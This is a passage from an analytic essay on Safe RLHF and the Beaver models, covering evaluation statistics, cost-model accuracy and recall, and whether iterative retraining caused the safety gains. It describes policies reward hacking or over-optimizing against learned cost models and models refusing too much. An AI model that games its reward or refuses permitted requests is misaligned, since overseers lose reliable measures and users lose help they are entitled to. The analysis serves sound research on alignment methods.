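The safety labels give the clearest result. About 2.45% of Beaver-v3's answers were harmful, compared with more than half of Alpaca-7B's. Dai and colleagues report no error bars, but chance could not explain a difference this large. With 500 prompts, for example, the 95% confidence interval for Beaver-v3's rate would be about 1.4% to 4.2%. Chance could still explain a gap of one or two percentage points between successive Beaver models.

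The researchers also had people and GPT-4 compare two models' answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They converted the results into Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess, and set Alpaca-7B's score to 1000. On the usual Elo scale, a model that leads by $\Delta$ points should win a comparison with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a different unit. Beaver-v3's gains over Alpaca-7B were:

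| Quality | Judge | Elo gain | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | GPT-4 | 244.91 | 80% |
| Helpfulness | People | 363.86 | 89% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-4 | 268.31 | 82% |
| Harmlessness | People | 237.98 | 80% |

Dai and colleagues call the GPT-4 and human judges "almost consistent". That is fair for harmlessness, but on helpfulness Beaver-v3 is expected to lose 20% of comparisons when GPT-4 judges and only 11% when people do.

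The safety labels account for most of the harmlessness result. Suppose judges always preferred a safe answer to an unsafe one and otherwise chose at random. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the harmful shares for Alpaca-7B and Beaver-v3, the expected win rate for Beaver-v3 is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{u_A-u_B}{2}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{0.5308-0.0245}{2}\approx 75\%$$

The human Elo scores imply 80%, so preferences between two safe answers or two unsafe ones need to explain only the last five points.

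The same calculation shows why harmlessness Elo measures progress poorly once harmful answers are rare. Cutting them from 10% to 2.45% of responses, a three-quarters reduction, would give the new model an expected win rate of only about 54% over the previous one, or a gain of 26 Elo points.

A fairly high win rate against Alpaca-7B is also easy to achieve. When Ji and colleagues applied Safe RLHF to Alpaca-7B using BeaverTails data in 2024, the resulting model beat the original in 76.8% of comparisons for helpfulness and 83.7% for harmlessness. Those rates are close to Beaver-v3's 80% and 82%, which are inferred from GPT-4's judgements. Beating such a weak starting model by this margin is good evidence of improvement, but it doesn't distinguish well between improved models.

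### The path from round to round

To track the intermediate models, Dai and colleagues scored answers from all four policies with the unified reward and cost models. Each policy generated one answer per prompt, always using the most likely next token. Alpaca-7B's answers were split almost evenly between costs below zero, which count as safe, and costs above it. Round one generally lowered the answers' costs, and round two left fewer of them above zero. Round three mainly raised rewards, while most answers stayed below zero cost.

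Dai and colleagues show the results for the intermediate models, Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2, only as points and bars in plots, and their conference slides don't give exact values either. The closest exact figures are the unsafe shares of the labelled training data, 30% for Beaver-v1 and 11% for Beaver-v2, but these can't be compared fairly because the prompts differed.

Dai and colleagues say the model was already safe enough by the third round, so training mainly preserved its harmlessness. This is how the adjustable weight on cost should work. But the harmlessness Elo scores can't confirm this explanation, because they would have changed little even if round three had removed most of the remaining harmful answers.

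The researchers also used a unified scoring model to choose between saved versions of each policy, which tends to inflate the chosen version's score, so the unified scores are not an independent check on the other measures. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026) provides some outside evidence that the scores track human opinion. It compared a Beaver-based judge with human labels on 100 answers and found 87% agreement on harmlessness and 81% on helpfulness. GPT-4o reached 91% and 79%, but the differences between the two judges are too small to mean much with so few answers.

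### What the judges counted as helpful

The helpfulness result is harder to interpret. If the human judges had ignored safety, as crowdworkers did when ranking answers for training, many of Alpaca-7B's harmful answers should have beaten Beaver-v3's refusals. Since 53% of Alpaca-7B's answers were harmful, Beaver-v3 could have won only about half of the comparisons. Its expected win rate of 89% suggests that the judges defined helpfulness differently from the crowdworkers.

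Beaver-v1's average reward was lower than Alpaca-7B's in the 2024 experiments by Peng and colleagues, possibly because the reward models had learned the crowdworkers' rule. A policy that stops supplying crime plans can lose reward even if most people would consider its answers better.

PKU-Alignment's *Beaver Model Card* gives an example of improvement on a harmful prompt. Alpaca-7B and the three Beaver models each answer "How can I launder money?" three times. Alpaca-7B describes methods such as opening a shell company, while every Beaver answer begins by telling the user that they cannot launder money. In the first set of answers, Beaver-v1's refusal is about 40 words, Beaver-v2's about 90 and Beaver-v3's about 145.

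Beaver-v3's longer answer is more informative than Beaver-v1's refusal, but some of the added detail only looks useful. The answer defines money laundering, describes the laws against it and estimates its size at 2 to 5 percent of the world's economic output. It attributes this estimate to a US Treasury agency, but the figure is usually credited to the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. It also invites the user to read more "here" but includes no link.

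GPT-4's instructions for judging helpfulness list nine factors, including accuracy, depth, politeness and references to reliable sources, but don't tell it to disregard safety. A polite refusal with plenty of background could therefore score well, especially against a short or careless answer. GPT-4 may still favour longer answers, although the instructions tell it not to.

GPT-4 was instructed to reward helpfulness even when judging harmlessness. It was to give a higher score to an answer that "follows the user's instructions and provides harmless information", and an answer that was safe in all 14 categories still had "to try to bring more helpful information". If both models answer safely, the more informative one can therefore win the harmlessness comparison without being safer. Because GPT-4's two Elo scores both partly measure helpfulness, a rise in both is weaker evidence than rises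 in two independent scores would be.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) kept the original prompts and the unified scoring models but replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5.1 as the judge. A stronger judge may make fewer mistakes, but if it follows the prompts, it will still reward helpfulness when scoring harmlessness.

### Early tests of Beaver-v1

The first outside tests could cover only part of the project, because PKU-Alignment did not release the weights of *beaver-7b-v3.0* until around April 2024. In November 2023, *Safer-Instruct* compared the official Beaver release with the original Alpaca, a version of Alpaca trained on Anthropic's data, and GPT-4. The tests included harmful prompts from three collections, the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, and several tests of general ability. The paper describes Beaver as a strong safety improvement over Alpaca.

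Simpler training can match or exceed Beaver-v1. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) trained models directly on preference data, for helpfulness and safety in turn, without reinforcement learning. The models used the same dataset as Beaver-v1, and most earned higher Elo scores. One version, which used a different training method for the safety stage, did much worse.

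An outside judge also rated Beaver-v1 less safe than its own cost model did. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, GPT-4o classified only about half of Beaver-v1's answers as safe. The two judges scored answers to different prompts, which could explain part of the gap, but a policy's score from the cost model used to train it is not a reliable estimate of its safety elsewhere.

### Beaver-v3 on other harmful prompts

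Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed independent test of the final model in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*. They gave Beaver-v3 and other open models four sets of prompts intended to produce harmful text. AdvBench contains direct harmful requests, ALERT contains red-team prompts and has a separate adversarial version, and RealToxicityPrompts tests whether a model continues text in a toxic way. They then used a classifier based on Llama 2 to judge whether each answer was harmless.

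| Harmless answers | Beaver-v3 | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 93.20% | 100.00% | 99.42% | 20.19% |
| ALERT | 91.83% | 98.62% | 95.18% | 79.08% |
| ALERT Adversarial | 94.80% | 98.32% | 95.08% | 66.68% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 85.07% | 87.91% | 89.49% | 85.82% |

This is good evidence that Beaver-v3's safety extends beyond the team's own prompts. Beaver-v3 did far better on the first three tests than Zephyr, a model trained for helpfulness without dedicated safety data, and came close to Meta's more heavily trained chat models. RealToxicityPrompts adds little evidence because all seven open models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored between 83% and 90%.

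The results also suggest that 2.45% is too low as a general estimate of how often Beaver-v3 gives harmful answers. Its failure rate was 5% to 8% on AdvBench and the two ALERT tests. These rates aren't exactly comparable with the 2.45% because the prompts and judge were different, but a model would be expected to fail more often on outside tests if its developers' own evaluation resembled its training data.

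The evidence on disguised attacks is mixed, and resistance to one set of attacks is weak evidence of resistance to another. Beaver-v3 did slightly better on the adversarial version of ALERT, which disguises its prompts, than on the ordinary one. But when Pandit and colleagues tried jailbreak prompts on a Safe RLHF model in 2025, their own cost model classified most of its answers as unsafe. That result may be due to their choice of cost model or to harder attacks.

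*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) tested Beaver-v3 with an added method that steers a model towards safe answers while it generates them. With this method, 100% of Beaver-v3's answers stayed within the cost limit, compared with 91.04% of Alpaca-7B's. The difference suggests that Beaver-v3 was easier to make safe. However, the prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, so they were probably similar to those in Beaver-v3's training.

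### Ordinary requests and general ability

Beaver-v3 did poorly on everyday instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and corrects for length. Beaver-v3 had a win rate of 1.00%, the lowest of the seven open models. Llama 2 7B Chat scored 7.60%, Zephyr 10.99% and Llama 3 8B Instruct 22.90%.

This result shows that a model can become much more helpful than Alpaca-7B, as measured mainly on safety prompts, and still be far behind other models on ordinary tasks. It doesn't establish that Safe RLHF made the model less helpful, because Zhang and colleagues did not test Alpaca-7B, and all the other models they tested were built on newer foundations than the original LLaMA. Dai and colleagues suggested that starting from Llama 2 could improve performance.

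Beaver-v3's basic language skills seem closer to those of Llama 2. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to, it scored 65.35%, against 66.46% for Llama 2 7B Chat. It was much worse at recognising hateful text, scoring 36.17% on the ToxiGen benchmark, where guessing would give about 50% because there are two possible answers. A model can evidently learn to avoid writing harmful answers without becoming good at identifying harmful text.

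Zhang and colleagues average these and ten similar tests into a "discriminative" safety score, which was 52.38 for Beaver-v3. The average is hard to interpret because it appears to treat higher scores on one test, CrowS-Pairs, as better. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a less stereotyped one, so 50% is ideal and higher scores indicate more bias. Beaver-v3's 56.23% was the best of the seven open models, but averaging it as an accuracy score lowered Beaver-v3's overall score relative to the others'.

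The largest gap in the evidence is how the model handles harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. A model can give fewer harmful answers by refusing any request that contains an alarming word, and neither the safety labels nor the harmful-prompt tests would penalize this. In one published red-team example, Beaver-v3 refused to give arguments for an unjust policy, which may show this problem but is a single case.

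*XSTest* (2023) directly tests models on safe prompts that a cautious model might wrongly refuse. Each model's answers were sorted by hand as full compliance, full refusal or a mixture. An answer that only offers alternatives counts as a full refusal, which matters for Beaver because its longer refusals often include advice on what to do instead. Nobody seems to have published XSTest results for any of the Beaver models, although the weights of all three are public.

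## Did retraining keep the cost model accurate on the new model's answers?

The retrained cost models ranked answers by harm about equally well in all three rounds, but after round one they became less accurate at telling safe answers from unsafe ones. Dai and colleagues did not report how an old cost model did on the same answers, so it is unclear how much worse it would have been.

They tested each round's scoring models on labelled answers kept out of training:

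| Held-out accuracy | Round one | Round two | Round three | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ranking by helpfulness | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |
| Cost model, ranking by harm | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Cost model, safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

The ranking rows show the share of pairs that the model ordered the same way the crowdworkers did. The last row shows the share of answers whose cost had the correct sign.

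### Three different tests

Dai and colleagues list each round's results under the name of the policy that the round's scoring models helped to train (Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 or Beaver-v3). But the answers labelled in each round came from the previous policy, so the 85.88% accuracy in round three almost certainly describes answers from Beaver-v2. No accuracy has been published for any cost model on Beaver-v3's answers.

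The prompts and the share of unsafe answers also changed between rounds, so a difference of a point or two means little. Dai and colleagues chose the training runs that did best on the test set, which probably raised all the figures slightly.

The ranking results are the easiest to compare across rounds, because guessing would get about 50% in any of them. The cost models' accuracies stayed within two points of each other, close to the most that the labels allow. Disagreement between crowdworkers limited accuracy on round-one harm rankings to somewhere between 67% and 79%. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, trained a newer safety reward model from Llama 3.1 8B, partly on Safe RLHF comparisons. It did only slightly better than the cost models, ranking 76% of a filtered set of these comparisons correctly.

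However, the ranking task changed as the policy improved. Both answers were safe in 41% of pairs in round one and 83% in round three. If the test pairs had the same mix, the round-three accuracy mostly measures how well the cost model ranks safe answers, and ranking every pair of unsafe answers wrongly would have lowered it by no more than six points. Steady ranking accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the later cost models could still judge degrees of serious harm.

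The unified models, which Dai and colleagues trained and tested on evenly balanced data from all three rounds, had the lowest ranking accuracy. Their test may have been harder, or it may be harder for a single model to fit answers from three different policies.

### The always-safe baseline

Safety classification accuracy is harder to interpret because safe answers became so common. If each test set had the same share of safe answers as that round's labelled pairs, a classifier that marked every answer safe would have scored about 49%, 70% and 89% in the three rounds. The round-three cost model scored 85.88%, which would be below the baseline for that round.

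This doesn't mean that the cost model was useless, since the always-safe classifier would never catch a harmful answer. The share of unsafe answers that a model catches is its recall. Write $s$ for the share of answers that are safe, $v$ for the share of safe answers classified correctly, and $u$ for recall on unsafe answers. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = s\,v + (1-s)\,u$$

Recall is lowest when the model makes all its mistakes on unsafe answers. Setting $v=1$ gives a minimum of $(\text{accuracy}-s)/(1-s)$, or zero if that is negative:

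| | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported accuracy | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |
| Always answering "safe" | 48.6% | 70.4% | 88.5% |
| Lowest possible recall on unsafe answers | 91.5% | 47.8% | 0% |

The round-one cost model must have caught at least nine in ten unsafe answers. In round three, the reported accuracy is consistent with the model catching any share of unsafe answers, from none to all.

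The safe shares count an answer once for every pair it appears in, so they may differ from the shares of distinct answers. Dai and colleagues don't report the mix of safe and unsafe answers in their test sets. If the round-three test had equal numbers of each, an accuracy of 85.88% would guarantee a recall of at least 72%. The same uncertainty affects the unified cost model, because "evenly balanced" could mean equal amounts from each round or equal numbers of safe and unsafe answers.

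Two hypothetical cost models show how much the accuracy figure can hide. Both classify 1,000 round-three answers, of which 885 are safe and 115 unsafe:

| | Cautious cost model | Lenient cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers missed | 23 | 92 |
| Safe answers wrongly flagged | 118 | 49 |
| Accuracy | 85.9% | 85.9% |

Training against the cautious model would push the policy away from 118 acceptable answers, which could teach it to refuse too much. The lenient model would give most of the harmful answers a negative cost, so producing them would help the policy meet the limit on average cost.

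The fall in accuracy from 95.62% to 84.54% after round one may partly reflect a harder task. A cost model that considered only the question would classify both answers in a pair the same way, so it would get one wrong whenever one answer was safe and the other unsafe. Its accuracy could not exceed 92.3% in round one, 91.2% in round two or 94.5% in round three. The round-one cost model exceeded this limit, so it must have used the answers too, but the questions alone could have accounted for much of its accuracy. Beaver-v1's failures were probably also harder to classify than Alpaca-7B's, since some of them combined a refusal with harmful details.

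### Recall, false alarms and calibration

Reporting recall on unsafe answers separately would have answered much of this question. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a check designed to do this for GPT-4o-mini as a safety judge. Its researchers drew 100 answers the judge had called safe and 100 it had called unsafe, then labelled them without seeing its verdicts. The judge agreed with the human labels 93% of the time, but 13 of its 14 mistakes were unsafe answers it had called safe. A random sample from a mostly safe policy would have contained few unsafe answers and so given a much less precise estimate of recall.

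False alarms also need to be measured separately. *RewardBench* (2024), a collection of tests for reward models, separates prompts that deserve a refusal from harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, tested as a reward model, scored the right answer higher on 80.5% of the prompts that deserved a refusal but on only 41.6% of the harmless ones.

Safe RLHF also depends on calibration, meaning that scores correspond to the right probabilities. The safety-label term in the cost model's loss treats $\sigma(C)$ as the probability that an answer is unsafe. Half of the answers with a cost of zero should therefore be unsafe, and about 4.7% of those with a cost of −3, the limit in the later rounds. If crowdworkers would label 20% of the answers scoring −3 as unsafe, a policy whose answers all scored −3 would meet the limit with about four times as many unsafe answers as the scores imply.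 The ranking and regularization terms also affect the scores, so good calibration isn't guaranteed even on answers like those in the training data.

A model can classify well and still be poorly calibrated. On BeaverTails, Jiang and colleagues measured classification with F1, which combines recall with the share of flagged answers that are unsafe. They also measured calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Qwen3-30B-Thinking had the best F1, 0.931 against 0.911 for their own model, but its calibration error was 0.110, compared with 0.017 for theirs. For Safe RLHF, the most useful calibration check would cover answers with costs near zero and near the limit. Dai and colleagues report no such check, and PKU-Alignment gives no accuracy, recall or calibration figures in the unified cost model's documentation.

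### The missing test

To find out how quickly a cost model goes stale, researchers would need to score the same answers with old and new cost models. The published classification results fill only the diagonal of this table:

| | Alpaca-7B's answers | Beaver-v1's answers | Beaver-v2's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-one cost model | 95.62% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Round-two cost model | Not reported | 84.54% | Not reported |
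| Round-three cost model | Not reported | Not reported | 85.88% |

The most important missing results are in the top row. If the round-one cost model had classified 84% of Beaver-v1's answers correctly, retraining would have added almost nothing by this measure, while 65% would be strong evidence that the old model no longer worked well. Without these figures, Dai and colleagues' accuracy results show that they could train a usable cost model on each new set of answers, but not that the previous model had become unusable.

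Filling in the table with the training data would still mix the effects of changing the policy and changing the prompts. The final evaluation offers a cleaner test because crowdworkers labelled answers from Alpaca-7B and all three Beaver models to the same prompts. Scoring those answers with each cost model would isolate the change in policy. Recall on Beaver-v3's answers would remain uncertain, since only 2.45% of them were harmful, or about 12 answers if there were 500 prompts.

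Other researchers could run much of this test without collecting new labels, because the three cost models are public and the conference archive contains the labelled pairs. They would need to exclude any pairs that Dai and colleagues used for training.

There is one weak clue that the round-one cost model underestimated harm in Beaver-v1's answers. In tests by Peng and colleagues, the cost model gave a positive cost to about 9% of Beaver-v1's answers, whereas crowdworkers labelled 30% of its answers unsafe in round two. But the prompts were different, and the round-two set included attacks that had already succeeded against Beaver-v1, so the gap may have little to do with the cost model. Peng and colleagues caution that the round-one models may evaluate answers inaccurately because of the distribution of the data.

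*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that over-optimization is hard to detect during training without labelled answers like those the policy is currently producing. Dai and colleagues plot the round-one cost model's average score during Beaver-v1's training, but a falling score could mean that the answers were becoming safer or that the policy was exploiting the cost model's errors. Labelling a few hundred answers from the middle of the run would have helped distinguish these explanations, and would have taken little work compared with the roughly 30,000 comparisons in each round.

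*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) includes a test of this kind for questions with known correct answers. It compared two fixed rewards with the true correctness of 25,600 answers per training run, sampled from a policy as it changed. The better reward had a calibration error of 0.074, against 0.141 for the other, and its average never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. A learned score therefore doesn't always become inaccurate quickly as the policy changes. Harm is harder to test because there is no answer key, so people would have to label samples during training.

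### Choosing when to stop

Dai and colleagues didn't measure how much accuracy their scoring models lost as the language model changed, but they treated this as a serious risk. They write that continued training with the same scoring models "can easily lead to the phenomenon of reward hacking", because those models predict human preferences correctly only within a limited range. They cite Gao and colleagues' work at OpenAI on over-optimization.

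The main safeguard within a round was choosing among saved versions of the policy, using a small human test and scores from the unified models. Only versions that looked good enough went on to the full evaluation by GPT-4 and people, which was too expensive to run on every version.

This was a sensible way to limit the damage, but it makes the plots of progress from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3 partly circular, because they use scores from the same unified models. Suppose five versions are equally good and the unified model's average score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest of the five scores will be about 0.35 too high on average. Dai and colleagues don't say how many versions they compared or how much weight they gave the human test, so the actual bias is unknown.

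The unified models also shared much of their training data with the models that supplied the rewards and costs. All of them started from LLaMA-7B and were trained on labels from the same crowdworkers, so a mistake in one could easily appear in another. For instance, if crowdworkers overrated long refusals, training would encourage long refusals and the unified reward model would also score them too highly.

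The problem is greatest for Beaver-v3. The unified models had not learned from any of its answers, so its scores required the most extrapolation.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends testing a policy with independent measures as well as the reward model that trained it. Dai and colleagues did this in their final evaluation. They measured the overall fall in harmful answers with human labels, so the circularity in the plots doesn't undermine that result. The plots are weaker evidence for what each round contributed, including the claim that round three mainly raised reward.

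### Experiments with repeated rounds

Gao and colleagues studied a single round, in which a fixed reward model became less reliable as the policy changed. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) extended the experiment to four rounds. A reward model with seven billion parameters again replaced human labellers. In each round it labelled the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, and a much smaller reward model learned from those labels. The policy had 410 million parameters. Most results cover eight random seeds.

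Retraining helped considerably. When the policy trained for too long against the first reward model, its true score fell sharply and became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model each time still had positive scores at such divergences. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

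Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of using the data and found that pooling the comparisons from every round worked best. Using only the newest comparisons, as the Beaver team probably did, clearly beat stopping after one round but did worse than pooling. A sample from all the rounds, the same size as one round's data, did about as well as the newest data alone, so the advantage of pooling seems to come largely from having more comparisons. Pooling may have mattered less for the Beaver models, which had around 30,000 comparisons in each round.

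With the smallest reward models, averaging the scores of old and new models brought no significant gain over using the newest one alone. Combining models helped more when they were larger.

Wolf and colleagues found that restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When they instead continued from the latest policy, as Safe RLHF does, an over-optimized policy was hard to repair even with a new reward model. Its average true score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

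This raises concern about the Beaver procedure, but Dai and colleagues trained much more cautiously. Their KL penalty was nominally a thousand times as strong, although the two projects' reward scales may differ. They also chose among saved versions before starting the next round, and Wolf and colleagues consider early stopping important for anyone who doesn't restart from the original policy. The human results for Beaver-v3 show nothing like the collapse in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

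*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) gives some further support for keeping old data. It updates the reward model using comparisons between a policy's answers before and after training, along with preference data from the first round. Leaving out the first-round data made the reward model slightly worse but had less effect on the policy.

### Updating a reward model without new labels

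Retraining in the Beaver rounds did two things at once. It gave the cost model new human judgements, and it shifted its attention to the kinds of answers that the latest policy produced. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the shift in attention can help by itself. They kept the original comparisons but gave each one a new weight:

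$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

If each answer in a pair is twice as likely under the new policy, their comparison counts four times as much. Training a reward model on the reweighted data fits it mainly to answers the policy still gives. On a summarization task and a chatbot task, repeating this several times during training produced better policies than ordinary RLHF with a fixed reward model.

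Ackermann and colleagues also explain why more labels from the old policy may not be enough. A reward model can rarely match human preferences perfectly, so improving its accuracy on some answers means allowing errors on others. Training on the old policy's answers favours accuracy on those answers, however many are labelled.

Reweighting has limits, especially for long answers. If every token in a 100-token answer becomes 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 130 times as likely, and a pair of such answers gets a weight of roughly 17,000. A few comparisons can dominate training unless developers shrink the weights. Reweighting also can't supply labels for behaviour that was missing from the old data. Alpaca-7B probably gave few of the half-refusals that appeared in Beaver-v1, so the cost model needed new examples of them.

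*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) likewise adapted a reward model to the current policy's answers throughout PPO training. The policy learned faster and earned a higher true reward than one trained against a fixed reward model. Together with Ackermann and colleagues' results, this is good evidence that a fixed reward model can limit a policy's improvement. For Safe RLHF, it would be useful to compare a cost model retrained on fresh human labels with an old one adapted without them.

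### The released cost models as judges

Other researchers have used the Beaver scoring models to judge answers from newer language models. This gives some evidence of how well the scoring models work on language models whose answers they weren't trained on.

*Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* provides the most direct evidence, by comparing Beaver's judgments with human labels. On harmlessness, Beaver agreed with people 87% of the time, compared with 82% for Llama Guard 4, a dedicated safety classifier, and 89% for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The other two models' figures both lie within Beaver's 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 92%. The result is still encouraging for a model built from the original LLaMA, though a recall figure would be more informative here too.

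GPT-4 was also used to repeat one of the study's comparisons between its new method and an earlier one. The new method led in helpfulness by 36.2 percentage points (wins minus losses) on Beaver's scores and by 25.8 on GPT-4's. It was slightly less harmless on both, by 5.5 and 2.0 points. If GPT-4 was right, Beaver's scores gave the correct direction for both differences but were less reliable on their size.

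Good agreement on one set of answers doesn't guarantee good agreement on another. In the test by Pandit and colleagues, a Safe RLHF cost model flagged most of the answers that experts considered safe.

Some researchers also use the scores in ways the models were not trained for. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* used the unified models to score answers of up to 2,048 tokens, although Dai and colleagues had trained their scoring models on inputs of at most 512. *SEDATE* (2026), a study of aggression in several languages, divided each cost by the length of the answer. This makes a long harmful answer look milder than a short one with the same cost, because the cost model gives one score to the whole answer instead of adding up harm token by token. *SEDATE* also checked its results with Llama Guard 3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which reduces the risk that an error in the Beaver model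 would decide the outcome.

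## Was it the retraining that produced the gains?

Retraining the reward and cost models probably helped, but the Beaver results cannot show how much. After round one, Dai and colleagues also changed the prompts, set a stricter limit on cost, gave the original instruction data less weight and trained the same policy for longer. They published no run that changed only one of these.

The ablations in Safe RLHF, experiments that remove or replace one part of the method, all concern round one. They support separate labelling, the adjustable weight on cost and the combined cost model. None compares a second round that uses a new cost model with one that keeps the old model.

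### Six changes at once

Each change should push the policy in a direction that we can roughly predict:

| Change after round one | Expected effect on harmlessness | Expected effect on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts added | Better | Worse if the policy learns to refuse too much |
| Smaller share of unsolved safety prompts | Worse | Better |
| New reward and cost models | Better if the old cost model missed new kinds of harm | Better if the old reward model had gone stale |
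| Stricter limit on average cost | Better | Worse |
| Less weight on Alpaca instruction data | Probably better | Higher learned reward, but perhaps weaker on ordinary tasks |
| More training, with a renewed reference model | Better until over-optimization sets in | Better until over-optimization sets in |

Apart from retraining, the most obvious explanation for the gains in round two is the stricter limit, because it acts directly on average cost. It is a weaker explanation for round three, when the limit stayed the same.

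The new mix of prompts partly offset the stricter limit. Suppose a policy's answers have an average cost of 2 on unsolved and red-team prompts and −4 on all the others. Even if its behaviour did not change, its overall average would fall from about −0.1 on the round-one prompts to −1.6 in round two and −2.3 in round three. In this example, the easier prompts cancel about half of the three-point tightening in round two. They also make it easier for very safe answers to offset harmful ones, a problem Peng and colleagues call safety compensation.

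Some evidence suggests that the mix of training prompts matters. Bai and colleagues made their policies less evasive by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. In the Beaver rounds, however, prompts unrelated to safety stayed at 27% to 30% of the total, so nearly all of the change in the mix was among the safety prompts.

There is less evidence about the effect of the instruction data. Alpaca's examples mostly show an assistant doing what the user asks, so giving them less weight should make refusals easier to learn. The lower weight could also have contributed to Beaver-v3's poor results on everyday instructions, but nobody has published a run that isolates its effect.

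The amount of training also grew, from about 16,000 prompts for Beaver-v1 to a cumulative 53,000 for Beaver-v3, counting each prompt once per pass. Simply continuing round one might have produced some of the later gains. Dai and colleagues stopped that round because they expected more training against the same scores to cause reward hacking, so retraining may have helped mainly by making further training safe. If so, the effect of retraining can't be separated from the effect of the additional training.

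### Did red-teaming make the model safer?

Dai and colleagues write that red-teaming "effectively aided" harmlessness. Their evidence is that the model became safer in the rounds that included it. But the model also became safer in round one, which had no red-team prompts, and round two introduced several other changes besides red-teaming.

The claim is still plausible. Red-team prompts were only about a tenth of each later set, but they made up 24% of the difficult prompts (unsolved and red-team combined) in round two and 40% in round three. The policy had the most to learn about safety from the difficult prompts. Without the red-team prompts, the round-three set would have had only 942 difficult prompts, compared with 3,491 in round one.

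A training run without the red-team prompts would test the claim directly. An easier check would be to split the final results by the source of each prompt, since the evaluation set includes a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks. If Beaver-v3 improved on Beaver-v1 only on those prompts, the model probably learned from red-teaming to resist particular attacks. An equal improvement on the other prompts would suggest a broader effect, though any of the other changes could have caused it.

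### Was the model already safe enough by round three?

Dai and colleagues believe that round three mostly preserved harmlessness because the model was already "sufficiently safe". If so, λ should have fallen, and training should have put more weight on reward.

The published evidence doesn't show that training put less weight on cost in round three, because Safe RLHF plots λ and average cost only for Beaver-v1. In round three, λ started at 1, twice its starting value in round two, so training at first put more weight on cost. But λ could then have fallen quickly, halving in about 25 updates if average cost had stayed one point under the limit.

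Even if λ did fall, "safe enough" would mean only that average cost was low on the training prompts. Nearly three-quarters of those prompts were either unrelated to safety or already solved, so the easier mix may have lowered λ while some harmful answers remained. The gain in helpfulness could also have come from round three's new reward model, its extra pass through the prompts or its halved weight on the instruction data.

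### Why not train once on all the data?

The team could have trained Alpaca-7B once with its unified reward and cost models and compared the result with Beaver-v3. In the preprint, Dai and colleagues say they needed intermediate models so that they could attack them to get new prompts.

The team had a good reason to collect the data round by round, since nobody could have found the weaknesses of Beaver-v1 before it existed. But that doesn't show that the final policy had to go through three rounds of reinforcement learning. Once the team had all the prompts and labels, it could have trained that policy in a single run.

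Safe RLHF doesn't show that each round needed a cost model trained only on that round's data. In round two, the team could have refitted the cost model to the data from both rounds and still produced a Beaver-v2 to red-team.

Pooling old and new data gives the cost model more unsafe answers to train on, while using only new data focuses it on the policy's current mistakes. The published accuracy figures cannot show which matters more, because the test sets differed.

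The explanation about intermediate models does not appear in the conference version of the paper. Dai and colleagues added an experiment to that version with a cost model trained on rankings alone, but this experiment also used round-one data, so it does not show whether retraining produced the gains.

### Controlled evidence from other projects

The best evidence that retraining can help by itself comes from simulated experiments by Wolf and colleagues. In one version, every round used the same prompts, number of comparisons, starting policy and number of policy training steps. The reward model learned only from the newest comparisons, so the main difference between rounds was which policy had written the answers. The fourth round still clearly beat the first.

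That rules out most of the alternative explanations that apply to the Beaver models. However, the improvement was greatest when the policy had moved far from its starting point, where the first reward model failed badly. Dai and colleagues tried to stop before that stage, so they may have gained less from retraining. This version of the experiment also used only four random seeds and a single reward model, with no separate measure of harm.

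Fresh data also did better in the controlled comparison by Bai and colleagues, but each policy was trained on prompts from its own comparison data, so new prompts may explain part of that result. The test is stronger evidence for collecting new data as a whole than for collecting new labels in particular.

### An experiment that would decide it

A direct test would start from Beaver-v1 and train four policies, combining the old or new cost model with the old or new prompts:

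| | Round-one prompts | Round-two prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Round-one cost model | A | B |
| Round-two cost model | C | D |

All four would use the same reward model, reference model, instruction data and amount of training. Let $H$ be the share of a policy's answers that people label harmful. The average benefit of the new cost model is then

$$\frac{(H_A-H_C)+(H_B-H_D)}{2}$$

and the average benefit of the new prompts is

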